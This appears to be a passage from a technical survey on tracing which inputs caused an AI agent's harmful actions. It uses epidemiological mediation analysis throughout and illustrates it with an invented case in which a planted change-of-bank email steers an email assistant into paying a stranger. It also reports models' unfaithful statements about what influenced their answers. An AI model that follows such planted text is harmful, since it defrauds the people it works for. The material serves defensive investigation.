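Letting the number of suspects vary helps only partly. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) traces wrong answers to poisoned documents in a database. The system scores each candidate document by its similarity to the question and its influence on the wrong answer, then uses clustering to separate poisoned documents from benign ones, so users don't have to set a number of suspects or a threshold in advance. But Zhang and colleagues limit their main problem to errors caused by poisoning, and treat recognising other errors as a separate task.

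In an example with invented rates, a company investigates 1,000 unwanted agent actions. Planted instructions caused 50 of them, and the other 950 were ordinary mistakes. One tool flags the right item in 90 percent of the attacks and no item in the rest, but it wrongly flags an item in 10 percent of the ordinary mistakes. Another tool also flags the right item in 90 percent of the attacks, but it flags an item in every case.

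| Tool | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| May name nobody | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Always names one item | 45 | 955 | 4.5% |

Both tools would have a recall of 90 percent on a planted-text test containing only attacks. If half of the 1,000 actions had come from attacks, 90 percent of the first tool's accusations would have been correct. With only 50 attacks, the tool would have to cut its false accusation rate from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent for the same share of its accusations to be correct.

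Few of the studies measure this rate directly. The 6 percent that Wang and colleagues reported for clean contexts was their detector's rate, not AttnTrace's. *AttriGuard* warns that false alarms can build up over a long task, because every legitimate tool call must pass a separate test. If each call had an independent 1 percent chance of failing its test, a clean task with 20 calls would have an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The paper suggests asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it.

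In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured false accusations as well as omissions, though in models' own statements about what they had relied on. They gave each model a question with a suggested answer and asked it to end by naming any information its answer depended on. They then removed the suggestion and sampled four new answers. If the original answer matched the suggestion but at most one new answer did, they counted the suggestion as influential. If the original answer did not match, or at least three new answers did, they counted it as non-influential. They excluded the remaining cases.

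| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |

GPT-5 mini credited 71 percent of influential suggestions, while the other nine frontier models credited only 1 to 31 percent. The second column shows that GPT-5 mini's statements are still almost worthless as evidence, which a test that counted only omissions would miss.

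Zhou and colleagues then trained models on the results of such removals. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions) rose from 0.49 to 0.86. But a simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree scored between 0.76 and 0.89, even though agreement doesn't show that the answer depended on the suggestion. When the answer and suggestion agreed, the trained models did better than chance, but most of their remaining errors came from confusing agreement with dependence.

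Their standard also tests whether an item was necessary. If email B is removed but email C stays in the mailbox, the assistant still pays the stranger nine times in ten, so at least three of four new runs would end in the same payment about 95 percent of the time. The rule would then class B as non-influential, and a tool that correctly named B as a contributing cause would be scored as making a false accusation.

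Developers can estimate a tool's false accusation rate by running it on many cases without planted text. Even if the tool makes no false accusations in 600 such cases, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 0.5 percent. The cases should include ordinary mistakes, such as payments that went astray because a supplier mistyped its own account number, because investigators have to tell these apart from attacks.

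## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects in epidemiology

Ablation and attention methods score how much an item influenced an output, but they don't show the route by which it acted. Epidemiologists use mediation analysis to study the routes by which a treatment affects people's health. A mediator is something that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease or alter how well the drug works. A patient's recovery may therefore be due to the drug, the aspirin or the combination.

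### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let *A* be 1 if a patient gets the drug and 0 if not, *M* be 1 if she takes aspirin, and *Y* be 1 if she recovers. *Y*(*a*) is her outcome if a doctor set the drug to *a*, and *M*(*a*) is whether she would then take aspirin. *Y*(*a*, *m*) is her outcome if the doctor set the drug to *a* and aspirin to *m*. These are counterfactuals, because we can observe at most a few of them for each patient. E[ ] is the average over patients, so the average of *Y* is the recovery rate.

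The rates below are invented. Suppose for now that the headache matters only because it leads to aspirin, and that a patient's choice about aspirin reveals nothing else about her chances.

| | Recovery rate without aspirin | Recovery rate with aspirin | Share who choose aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drug | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

With patients free to choose, 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.71 recover on the drug and 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.32 recover without it. Pearl distinguishes four effects:

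- Total effect: E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)] = 0.71 − 0.32 = 0.39.
- Controlled direct effect: E[*Y*(1, *m*)] − E[*Y*(0, *m*)], with everyone's aspirin fixed at *m*. It is 0.20 if nobody takes aspirin and 0.40 if everybody does.
- Natural direct effect: E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))]. Each patient gets the drug but takes only the aspirin she would have taken without it. This is 0.56 − 0.32 = 0.24.
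- Natural indirect effect: E[*Y*(0, *M*(1))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))]. Each patient goes without the drug but takes the aspirin she would have taken with it. This is 0.37 − 0.32 = 0.05.

The controlled direct effect helps a doctor decide whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment. The natural direct effect helps the manufacturer, which may be planning a version of the drug that causes no headaches. Patients taking that version would go back to their usual aspirin use, and 56 percent would recover. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables fixed can block the route through aspirin but not the direct route.

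### The order of subtraction

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0.29, although the total effect is 0.39. To split the total exactly, one can write it as E[*Y*(1, *M*(1))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))], then add and subtract the recovery rate for the drug with no-drug aspirin:

total = {E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))]} + {E[*Y*(1, *M*(1))] − E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))]}

The first bracket is the natural direct effect. The second is an indirect effect, but it measures the effect of the extra aspirin in patients already on the drug. Adding and subtracting E[*Y*(0, *M*(1))] instead gives a different split.

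| What changes first | Direct part | Indirect part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 0.56 − 0.32 = 0.24 | 0.71 − 0.56 = 0.15 | 0.39 |
| The aspirin | 0.71 − 0.37 = 0.34 | 0.37 − 0.32 = 0.05 | 0.39 |

Aspirin therefore accounts for either 38 percent or 13 percent of the effect. The two effect sizes behind these percentages differ by 0.10. Aspirin raises recovery by 0.30 with the drug and by only 0.10 without it, and the drug leads an extra half of the patients to take aspirin, so the difference is 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.10. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call this difference a mediated interaction. It has to count toward one part of the effect or the other, a choice they describe as often somewhat arbitrary.

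Pearl proved that the total effect of starting the drug equals the natural direct effect of starting it minus the natural indirect effect of stopping it. In a linear model without interactions, stopping exactly reverses starting, so it makes no difference whether the direct or indirect route is switched on first. In other models, the order can completely change how the effect is divided between the routes. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for her, switching on the direct route first attributes her whole recovery to the indirect route, while switching on the indirect route first attributes it all to the direct route.

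The names are also inconsistent. James Robins and Sander Greenland, who defined these effects in 1992, called the smaller indirect effect in this example "pure" and the larger one "total". Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the pure one, 0.05. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, use the same name for the total one, 0.15, so readers need the formula to interpret the term.

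### The assumptions

Researchers can observe *Y*(1) in treated patients and *Y*(0) in untreated ones, but nobody observes *Y*(1, *M*(0)) in a patient whose aspirin use depends on the drug. The figure of 0.56 came from what statisticians call the mediation formula:

E[*Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′))] = Σₘ E[*Y* | *A* = *a*, *M* = *m*] × P(*M* = *m* | *A* = *a*′)

For *a* = 1 and *a*′ = 0, this is 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.2. The formula takes recovery rates from treated patients and aspirin rates from untreated ones. Four kinds of assumption justify combining them:

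1. Consistency. A patient who in fact took the drug has the outcome *Y*(1), and likewise for aspirin. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) adds a further requirement for the imagined cases: if a patient would have taken aspirin without the drug, then *Y*(1, *M*(0)) must equal *Y*(1, 1). Aspirin that a doctor assigns must therefore work just like aspirin the patient chooses.

2. Positivity. Every kind of patient must have some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it, and in both groups some must take aspirin and some must not. If all treated patients took aspirin, the data would contain no recovery rate for the drug alone.

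3. No unmeasured confounding of any link. Nothing unrecorded may influence both the drug and recovery, both the drug and aspirin, or both aspirin and recovery. Randomizing the drug takes care of the first two links. It doesn't take care of the third, because sicker patients may take more aspirin, so researchers must also record how sick patients were at the start.

4. Independence across counterfactual worlds. For every *m*, *Y*(*a*, *m*) must be independent of *M*(*a*′), at least among patients with the same recorded background, even when *a* and *a*′ differ. Knowing whether a patient would take aspirin without the drug must tell us nothing about how she would do on it.

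The fourth assumption is the controversial one. Pearl's model implies it because each variable in it has its own independent source of chance. Robins favoured a weaker model whose assumptions each involve only one imagined treatment at a time, and the same diagram can represent either model. Two researchers can therefore agree on every arrow in the diagram but disagree about whether the data determine a natural effect.

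### Why no trial can check the last assumption

A trial that assigned both the drug and the aspirin would establish the distribution of *Y*(1, *m*), and a second trial that withheld the drug would establish the distribution of *M*(0). Neither would show how the two are related in the same patient. To find *Y*(1, *M*(0)) directly, a doctor would have to withhold the drug, record the patient's aspirin use, return her to exactly her earlier state, and then give her the drug with the same aspirin use. Nobody can reset a patient in this way. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that no physical experiment can ensure the assumption.

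Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, explain how this assumption could fail without any evidence of it in the data. They ask how much of the effect of knee replacement on quality of life comes from faster walking, and imagine a gene that slows walking only in people with a natural knee and lowers quality of life only in people who have had surgery, by impairing healing and leaving scars.

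Within either group, the gene never affects both walking speed and quality of life by separate routes, so there is no confounding. But the patients who would walk slowly without surgery are the same patients who would scar after it, so *M*(0) and *Y*(1, *m*) are related. No one has found a gene with exactly these properties, but Andrews and Didelez point to evidence that walking speed and scarring each have a genetic component.

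Without the fourth assumption, the data give only a range for the recovery rate. In the aspirin example, 80 percent of patients would take no aspirin if untreated, and 50 percent would recover on the drug without aspirin, so between 30 and 50 percent must belong to both groups. The other 20 percent would take aspirin if untreated, and 80 percent of all patients would recover on the drug with aspirin, so between 0 and 20 percent must belong to both of these groups. Adding the two lower limits and the two upper limits gives a recovery rate between 0.30 and 0.70, compared with 0.56 from the formula.

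The natural direct effect therefore lies between −0.02 and 0.38, and the indirect effect that makes up the rest of the total lies between 0.01 and 0.41. As with the probability of necessity, larger trials wouldn't narrow these ranges. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting such bounds whenever possible, because they show how much a precise answer depends on the assumption. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, so researchers can sometimes use a different one. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026) still lists the original assumption as untestable and includes bounds and sensitivity analysis among the alternatives.

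### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

So far the headache has mattered only because it leads to aspirin. Suppose it also harms recovery directly, by keeping patients awake, and call it *H*. Doctors may also advise patients on the drug to take aspirin whether or not they have a headache. The causal graph now has four variables, and four routes lead from the drug to recovery:

- *A* → *Y*, the drug's own action
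- *A* → *M* → *Y*, through aspirin taken on the doctor's advice
- *A* → *H* → *Y*, through lost sleep
- *A* → *H* → *M* → *Y*, through aspirin taken for the headache

To define a path-specific effect, Pearl changes the drug from 0 to 1 along the chosen routes only. Along all other routes, variables keep the values they would have had without the drug. The effect along *A* → *M* → *Y* is

E[*Y*(0, *H*(0), *M*(1, *H*(0)))] − E[*Y*(0)],

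and the effect along *A* → *H* → *Y* is

E[*Y*(0, *H*(1), *M*(0, *H*(0)))] − E[*Y*(0)].

The first expression uses one version of the headache, *H*(0), throughout, but the second uses two, because recovery has to respond to the headache the patient would have with the drug, while her aspirin use has to respond to the headache she would have without it. In 2005, Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl named such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who gives testimony and then retracts it.

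*Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators* (Zhou, 2020) states their criterion for effects in which the treatment stays at one level on every route not chosen. Under Pearl's model, data can determine such an effect if and only if the chosen routes contain no recanting witness, which is a variable on a chosen route that also has an unchosen route to the outcome. The effects of the two headache routes can't be separated, but their combined effect can be determined because the two together include every route out of the headache.

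A simplified case shows why even perfect data don't help. Suppose 30 percent of patients get a headache without the drug and 60 percent get one with it, and the drug does nothing else. Patients take aspirin exactly when they have a headache, and they fail to recover only if they have a headache and take no aspirin. Everybody recovers with or without the drug, so its total effect is zero.

To isolate *A* → *H* → *Y*, we assign each patient the headache status she would have with the drug and the aspirin use she would have without it. She then fails to recover if the drug gives her a headache she would not otherwise have had. If everyone who gets headaches without the drug also gets them with it, this happens to 60 − 30 = 30 percent of patients. If the drug relieves all of those headaches and causes new ones in other people, it happens to 60 percent. The effect along this path could therefore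 be anywhere from −0.6 to −0.3, and the effect through aspirin taken for the headache, from 0.3 to 0.6, offsets this exactly.

Researchers could record every headache and still not know which case they had. Pearl's independence assumption does not help either, because it concerns different variables, whereas *H*(0) and *H*(1) are the same variable in two worlds and share the same source of chance. Assuming monotonicity, which here means that the drug never prevents a headache, would fix the answer at −0.3.

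The headache also makes it hard to answer the simpler question of how much of the drug's effect runs through aspirin. That effect includes *A* → *M* → *Y* and *A* → *H* → *M* → *Y* but not *A* → *H* → *Y*, so the headache is again a recanting witness. The headache confounds the link between aspirin and recovery, and the usual remedy is to compare patients with the same headaches. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that this comparison would also block *A* → *H* → *M* → *Y*, which is part of the effect in question. *Non-parametric efficient causal mediation with intermediate confounders* (2019) calls this a fundamental limitation of natural effects, since variables like the headache are likely in practice.

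Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, discuss earlier analyses suggesting that adequate prenatal care raised the risk of preterm birth through preeclampsia, a disorder that involves high blood pressure in pregnancy. One possible explanation is that prenatal care persuades women to stop smoking, and that withdrawal makes preeclampsia worse. Prenatal care might still reduce preterm births along the path that runs through preeclampsia but not smoking, which is the path that interests doctors.

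### Ways around the recanting witness, and their costs

The simplest approach is to treat the headache and the aspirin as one joint mediator. Researchers can then separate the drug's direct effect from everything that passes through either of them. But this loses detail. In the simplified case, the joint effect is zero even though one route is harmful and another is helpful. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* splits the effect further into the direct effect, everything through the first mediator, and whatever goes through the second mediator but not the first. This still combines the two routes through the headache.

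Interventional effects answer a different question. Each patient gets a random draw from the aspirin use of a group, such as all untreated patients, in place of the aspirin she would have taken. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), by Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, is an early source of the idea. In the first aspirin example, the recovery rate on the drug with such draws is again 0.56, but deriving it no longer requires the fourth assumption. A trial could in principle test this rate by assigning aspirin at random to 20 percent of treated patients.

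The draws break the link between a patient's aspirin use and everything else about her. In the simplified headache case, 60 percent of patients on the drug have headaches and 60 percent take aspirin. If aspirin is assigned at random at that rate, 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 percent have a headache but no aspirin, and don't recover. Without the drug, 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent don't recover. The interventional direct and indirect effects therefore sum to −0.03, although the true total effect is zero.

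An interventional effect along a route can also be nonzero even if the drug helps no patient by that route. Suppose the drug increases aspirin use only among patients whom aspirin can't help, and aspirin helps only patients whose use the drug doesn't change. Then no patient recovers because the drug led her to take aspirin. But if researchers haven't recorded which group each patient belongs to, the random draws increase aspirin use among patients whom aspirin helps, so the interventional indirect effect is positive.

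Separable effects rely on splitting the treatment into parts. If one ingredient fights the disease and another causes the headaches, a manufacturer could make a tablet with only the first, and a trial could compare it with the full drug. The cross-world quantity then becomes an ordinary result about a new tablet. Researchers have to defend the claim that each ingredient acts only along its own routes, and many treatments have no such parts. Splitting the treatment also doesn't remove the recanting witness, because the headache ingredient starts both headache routes at once. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (Gong and Zhu, 2021) criticizes the 2020 version by Robins and others for this limit.

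Gong and Zhu's alternative sends the information "drug taken" along only one route, and it works even when there is a recanting witness. It does this by drawing fresh, independent values for the chance influences along that route, so the result describes a combination of two similar patients rather than the same patient under two treatments.

### Recanting twins

Iván Díaz's recanting-twins method also uses random draws, but only for the recanting witness, which here is the headache. For each patient, it draws a twin headache value from patients with the same recorded background and drug setting. One route uses the patient's own headache and the other uses the twin's, so no variable has to take two values at once. The total effect then splits into one term for each of the four routes and a fifth term, which is zero if any of the arrows that make the headache a recanting witness is missing.

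In the simplified case, the twin effect along *A* → *H* → *Y* is −0.21. When aspirin use is determined by a twin who did not take the drug, the probability that a patient has an untreated headache is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 if the patient's own headache comes from the world with the drug, and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if it comes from the world without it. A similar calculation gives 0.18 for *A* → *H* → *M* → *Y*, and the fifth term is 0.03. Both path effects have the right sign, but −0.21 lies outside the range of −0.6 to −0.3 that contains the natural effect.

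Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, describe how far twin effects can be trusted as substitutes for natural effects. A twin effect is zero whenever its route carries no effect for any individual, but an interventional effect may not be. A twin effect has the same sign as the natural effect if the route works in the same direction for everybody. The two are equal if the outcome follows a linear model in which the witness and the later mediator don't interact.

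Outside these conditions, Le and colleagues compared the two by simulation. They tried 320 combinations of settings in each of several scenarios, and checked whether the natural and twin effects put the four routes in the same order of size and gave the two disputed routes the same signs. These are the results for the four scenarios with a continuous mediator, in the place of aspirin:

| Witness and outcome | Different ranking | Different sign, *A* → *H* → *Y* | Different sign, *A* → *H* → *M* → *Y* |
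|---|---|---|---|
| Both continuous | 37.5% | 8.1% | 18.8% |
| Yes-or-no witness, continuous outcome | 59.7% | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| Continuous witness, yes-or-no outcome | 47.8% | 27.5% | 18.4% |
| Both yes-or-no | 56.2% | 24.1% | 36.7% |

The abstract gives 15 to 56 percent for ranking disagreements, which doesn't fit the 59.7 percent in the results. These percentages don't measure how often twins mislead in practice, because Le and colleagues chose the settings without a particular medical problem in mind. Some errors were also small. When the witness and outcome were both yes-or-no variables, effects with opposite signs typically differed by less than 0.05.

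The disagreements became more common as the correlation between the witness's two counterfactual values became more negative. This is worrying because researchers cannot estimate that correlation from any data. They can estimate the fifth term, but it did not predict the disagreements.

Le and colleagues provide bounds that researchers can calculate from data. For example, the combined error of the two disputed twin effects, relative to their natural counterparts, is at least the difference between the two pairs' sums. In the headache case, this lower bound is 0.03, but the actual errors add up to at least 0.21, so a small bound does not mean the errors are small.

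### When nobody recorded the witness

The effect along *A* → *M* → *Y* uses only one version of the headache, so data can determine it, but the standard formula requires a record of who had headaches. In *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, Wu, Bai and Cui (2026) show how two proxies can replace that record.

A sleep log and a report of missed work might serve as proxies for the headache if they met strict conditions. Among patients with the same headache, treatment and background, the first proxy must give no further information about aspirin or recovery. The second must be related to the drug, the aspirin and the first proxy only through the headache and the recorded background. Both must vary enough to distinguish the headache's possible values, so a headache with five levels of severity needs proxies with at least five levels each. The method then solves equations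 for "bridge" functions of the proxies and uses them in place of the missing headache data.

Bai and colleagues use proxies for a different problem, in which smoking is recorded but an unmeasured factor, such as exposure to violence, affects prenatal care, smoking, preeclampsia and preterm birth. Both papers extend the analysis of a route that researchers could already study to messier data. Neither separates the two routes that share a recanting witness, and both still assume independence across counterfactual worlds.

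### Several mediators

The number of possible path-specific effects grows very quickly with the number of mediators. If *K* mediators occur in a known order, a route from treatment to outcome can pass through any combination of them, so there are 2ᴷ routes. The effect along one route depends on whether the treatment is on or off along each of the others, so with two mediators there are four routes and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each effect.

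Each of the four routes has eight versions, so choosing one version per route gives 8⁴ = 4,096 sums. Daniel and colleagues show that only 24 of these always equal the total effect, one for each of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 orders in which the four routes can be switched on. Zhou counts the coarser splits that data can determine under Pearl's assumptions. With *K* mediators, each split has one direct part and one part per mediator, so there are (*K* + 1)! possible orders.

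| Mediators | Routes | Versions of each route's effect | Full decompositions | Coarser decompositions that data can determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 40,320 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | about 21 trillion | 120 |

Daniel and colleagues suggest averaging over the 24 orders to get a single summary effect for each route, though they know of no intuitive interpretation of this average when there are two or more mediators. The average is a Shapley value with routes in place of emails.

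The choice of order may matter little in a given study. Daniel and colleagues examined heavy drinking and blood pressure in 1,275 men in Izhevsk, Russia, with two mediators, body mass index and the liver enzyme GGT. Heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 millimetres of mercury (95 percent confidence interval 3.89 to 11.37). Depending on the version, the route through GGT alone accounted for 2.85 to 3.10 of this and the direct route for 5.07 to 5.25. All 24 decompositions were similar because the interactions were weak.

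Body mass index was a recanting witness here, since it affects both GGT and blood pressure. Daniel and colleagues therefore varied the unknown correlation between a man's body mass index if he drinks heavily and if he doesn't from zero to one, and the results hardly changed. They were more concerned that GGT may reflect how much a man drinks better than a yes-or-no label for heavy drinking does, which would make the route through GGT look more important than it is.

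## Following influence through reasoning, tool results and memory

The definitions from epidemiology apply to the invoice case. The stranger's email corresponds to the drug, the assistant's reasoning note to the aspirin, and the outcome is a payment to the stranger. Unlike an epidemiologist, who can only imagine some combinations of drug and aspirin, an investigator can restart the assistant from a saved state and run the equivalent combinations of email and note.

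### The email and the note

To keep the example small, suppose the colleague never wrote a reminder, so the change-of-bank email is the only message with the stranger's account number. The assistant reads the mailbox, writes a note and then calls the payment tool. With the email in the mailbox, it always writes a tainted note, which gives the stranger's number as the supplier's new account. Without the email, it always writes a clean note, which gives the number on the genuine invoice. The investigator can also mix the two by pasting a note from one kind of run into the other. These rates are again invented:

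| What the assistant reads before paying | Probability that it pays the stranger |
|---|---|
| Email and tainted note | 0.90 |
| Tainted note, no email | 0.70 |
| Email and clean note | 0.30 |
| Clean note, no email | 0.02 |

The email's total effect is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. As with the drug, there are two ways to split it:

| What changes first | Direct part | Part through the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
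| The email | 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.88 |
| The note | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68 | 0.88 |

The note accounts for 68 percent of the email's effect by the first calculation and 77 percent by the second. The figures differ because the email and the note partly duplicate each other, so each adds less when the other is present. The difference is small here, and the investigator could safely report that at least two thirds of the email's effect passed through the note.

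The company may find the four separate differences more useful than a percentage, because each answers a question about repairs:

- 0.60 is the reduction in risk if someone had cleaned the note and left the email in place.
- 0.68 is the risk the note adds by itself, for example in a later session, after someone has deleted the email.
- 0.28 is the risk the email still adds when the note is clean.
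- 0.20 is the reduction in risk if the company deletes the email but leaves the tainted note.

Real notes vary from run to run. If the assistant wrote the tainted note in only 80 percent of runs with the email, it would pay the stranger in 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 78 percent of those runs, and the total effect would be 0.76. The split would be 0.28 and 0.48 with the email changed first, or about 0.22 and 0.54 with the note changed first. The investigator would have to sample many notes of each kind, because a single recorded note might be atypical.

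### Deleting the email too late

An auditor usually starts from a finished log. The obvious test is to delete the email, keep everything after it, and ask the model for the payment call again. In the table, this lowers the rate from 0.90 to 0.70, an effect of 0.20. The email's total effect is 0.88, but the test misses most of it because the tainted note, which contains the stranger's number, is still in the context. On the logarithmic scale that many tools use, the email would score log(0.90/0.70) = 0.25 in this test, and log(0.90/0.02) = 3.81 if the auditor removed it before the assistant wrote the note.

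Late deletion also makes the note look like the main cause. Replacing the tainted note with a clean one lowers the rate by 0.60, so a ranking of the items in the finished log would put the assistant's own note well above the stranger's email. A hasty auditor might report a reasoning error, although the assistant would never have written that note without the email. If the note alone produced the payment 90 percent of the time, late deletion would give the email a score of zero.

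This risk applies to any method that removes items from a fixed transcript, and it is a good reason for CausalArmor to mask the agent's earlier reasoning before the agent chooses again. To measure the email's total effect, the investigator has to remove it when the mailbox search returns it, then let the assistant write a new note and continue from there. Deleting the email later is the right test only if she wants to know whether removing it from a session already under way would stop the next payment.

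### Running both worlds

For the assistant, observing *Y*(1, *M*(0)), here the outcome with the email but with the note from a run without it, takes three steps:

1. Restore the state just before the search results arrive, remove the email, and let the assistant write its note.
2. Save that note and restore the same state again, this time with the email.
3. Insert the saved note in place of the one the assistant would have written, and let it choose a payment.

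Repeating this many times gives the rate of 0.30 in the table. The assumptions behind this rate are also easier to justify, because the assistant's payment step depends on the text it reads and on the software's random draws. If the investigator controls all of that text and the draws for the note and the payment are independent, no hidden factor links the note and the payment. Pearl's assumption of independence across counterfactual worlds then follows from how the software works.

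The investigator can also handle a recanting witness, a variable that must take different values along different causal routes. Suppose the assistant writes a note, then uses its wording to search for the supplier in an online directory. The note now affects the payment both directly and through the search result. To isolate the route from email to note to payment, the investigator needs the payment step to read the tainted note and the search to use the clean one. She can do this because, unlike a patient's symptom, the note can exist in two versions at once. She runs the search from the clean note, saves the result, and puts it beside the tainted note in a context without the email. She then compares the payment rate in that context with the rate in a fully clean run.

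A subtler form of the difficulty in the headache example remains. That example depended on which patients had headaches in both worlds, and this analysis depends on which clean note is paired with which tainted note. The investigator could fix the pairs by using the same random seed for both notes. But two sampling programs can give every token the same probability and still pair the notes differently, and once two texts diverge, the same random number may select unrelated words. The answer would then depend partly on how the sampling software was written. Drawing the two notes independently, much as the recanting-twins method does with headaches, is probably easier to defend, but the audit should state which method she used.

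She also needs enough runs to tell whether the order matters. The two direct effects in the email-and-note table differ by 0.08. The standard error of that difference is about 0.07 with 100 runs of each combination and about 0.02 with 1,000.

### Choices that more runs cannot settle

More runs cannot determine which order to use, and the published names are ambiguous. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses NIE for the necessary indirect effect, which is the fall in the outcome when the cause stays and only the mediator is reset. In the invoice case, this effect is 0.60, whereas Pearl's natural indirect effect, also abbreviated NIE, is 0.68.

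The second choice is which clean note to use as the reference condition. It could be the note the assistant writes when the email is absent, an empty note, or the tainted note with the account number corrected. Suppose that with the email and an empty note, the assistant pays the stranger 55 percent of the time because it no longer has its own record of the genuine number. The effect through the note, with the email present, would fall from 0.60 to 0.35 although the incident is the same. Jin and Rinard, who study what models learn in training, warn that an inappropriate baseline mixes its own difference from the original into the result. The note written without the email seems the best default for an audit, since it is the one the assistant would have written if the email had never arrived.

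Mixed runs can also give the assistant inconsistent texts. In one, the assistant reads an email announcing new bank details and then its own note giving the old number. In the other, its note may refer to an email that isn't in the mailbox. A careful model might look for the missing email or suspect tampering. The rates of 0.30 and 0.70 would then partly measure its response to a contradiction that never arises in normal use. The investigator can reduce the problem by editing the notes so that they don't name their source, and she can count how often the assistant remarks on a mismatch. The total effect is more reliable than either way of splitting it, because it depends only on the rates of 0.90 and 0.02, which come from unmixed runs.

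### Splitting at the first link

The investigator can avoid recanting witnesses by grouping the routes more coarsely, according to which step reads the email directly. In the run with the directory search, three steps have the email in their context: writing the note, choosing the search and making the payment. For each of these steps, she chooses whether to include the email. The rest of the run then happens once, using whatever text the earlier steps produce.

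Routes that leave the email by the same link are switched on or off together, so no variable has to take two values at once. The search and the payment both use the same version of the note. The payment may combine influences from several first links, but it still has one set of inputs and one output. The drawback is that the effect of the link into the note includes all of the note's later effects, whether or not they pass through the search.

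Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, used this kind of split to study chatbots with long-term memory. A wrong answer can first carry over into later conversation when the chatbot saves it to memory or when the user asks a follow-up question that takes it for granted. At the third turn of each conversation, the researchers replaced the chatbot's answer with either a correct version or one that differed by a single wrong fact. They chose separately which version to give to the program that updates the memory and which to give to the simulated user. This produced four trajectories, with the error entering through the memory, the user's question, both or neither. Each conversation then ran for 12 more turns without interference.

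The researchers built 144 conversations about topics such as a user's plans, preferences and routines, and ran them on two models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B. They kept only the cases where the wrong answer put the error into memory and the correct answer did not, which left 125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. The study therefore measures what happens after an error is saved, not how often a chatbot saves one.

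In the first turn after the error, the total effect on ordinary replies was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.64 for OLMo. By the twelfth turn, it had fallen to 0.04 and 0.07. But an error that had disappeared from ordinary replies could still be in memory, and a direct question about the fact could bring it out. The memory link had the more lasting effect. The interaction between the links was mostly negative or near zero, as it is for the email and the note. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is also because the two links have overlapping consequences.

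They then tested repairs on Qwen by applying each repair once, just before the third turn after the error. They measured the remaining effect as the average increase in wrong answers to direct questions, compared with a conversation that never contained the error.

| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | |
| Restore the conversation, keep the memory | 0.129 | 27.5% |
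| Restore the memory, keep the conversation | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Restore both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

This is good evidence that the path effects are meaningful, because repairing the link with the larger effect also helped more. For the bookkeeper's company, it suggests cleaning the assistant's memory as well as the conversation. However, the injected item was a factual error rather than a planted instruction, and a larger Qwen model both played the user and judged the results. A second judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with the Qwen model on 92 percent of 35,280 judgements, and every total effect had the same direction under its scores.

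The type of memory also mattered. The error gradually faded when the chatbot rewrote one running summary after each turn, but it remained in memory when the chatbot stored each exchange as a separate entry. An investigator who finds that an assistant no longer repeats a false account number should therefore check its memory before closing the case.

### A stored note that the assistant never retrieves

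A stored note can influence a payment only if the assistant retrieves it. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) write a memory's effect on the answer to a given question as the probability that the system retrieves it multiplied by its effect once retrieved. If the assistant retrieved the tainted note in one session out of ten, and the note then raised the chance of a payment to the stranger by 0.68, its average effect would be 0.068.

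If the investigator deletes the note from the store and replays a session that had not retrieved it, nothing changes and the note scores zero. That score is correct for that session, but it does not measure the effect the note would have in a session that did retrieve it. Epidemiologists would call this a failure of positivity, because the data contain no case in which the model read the note.

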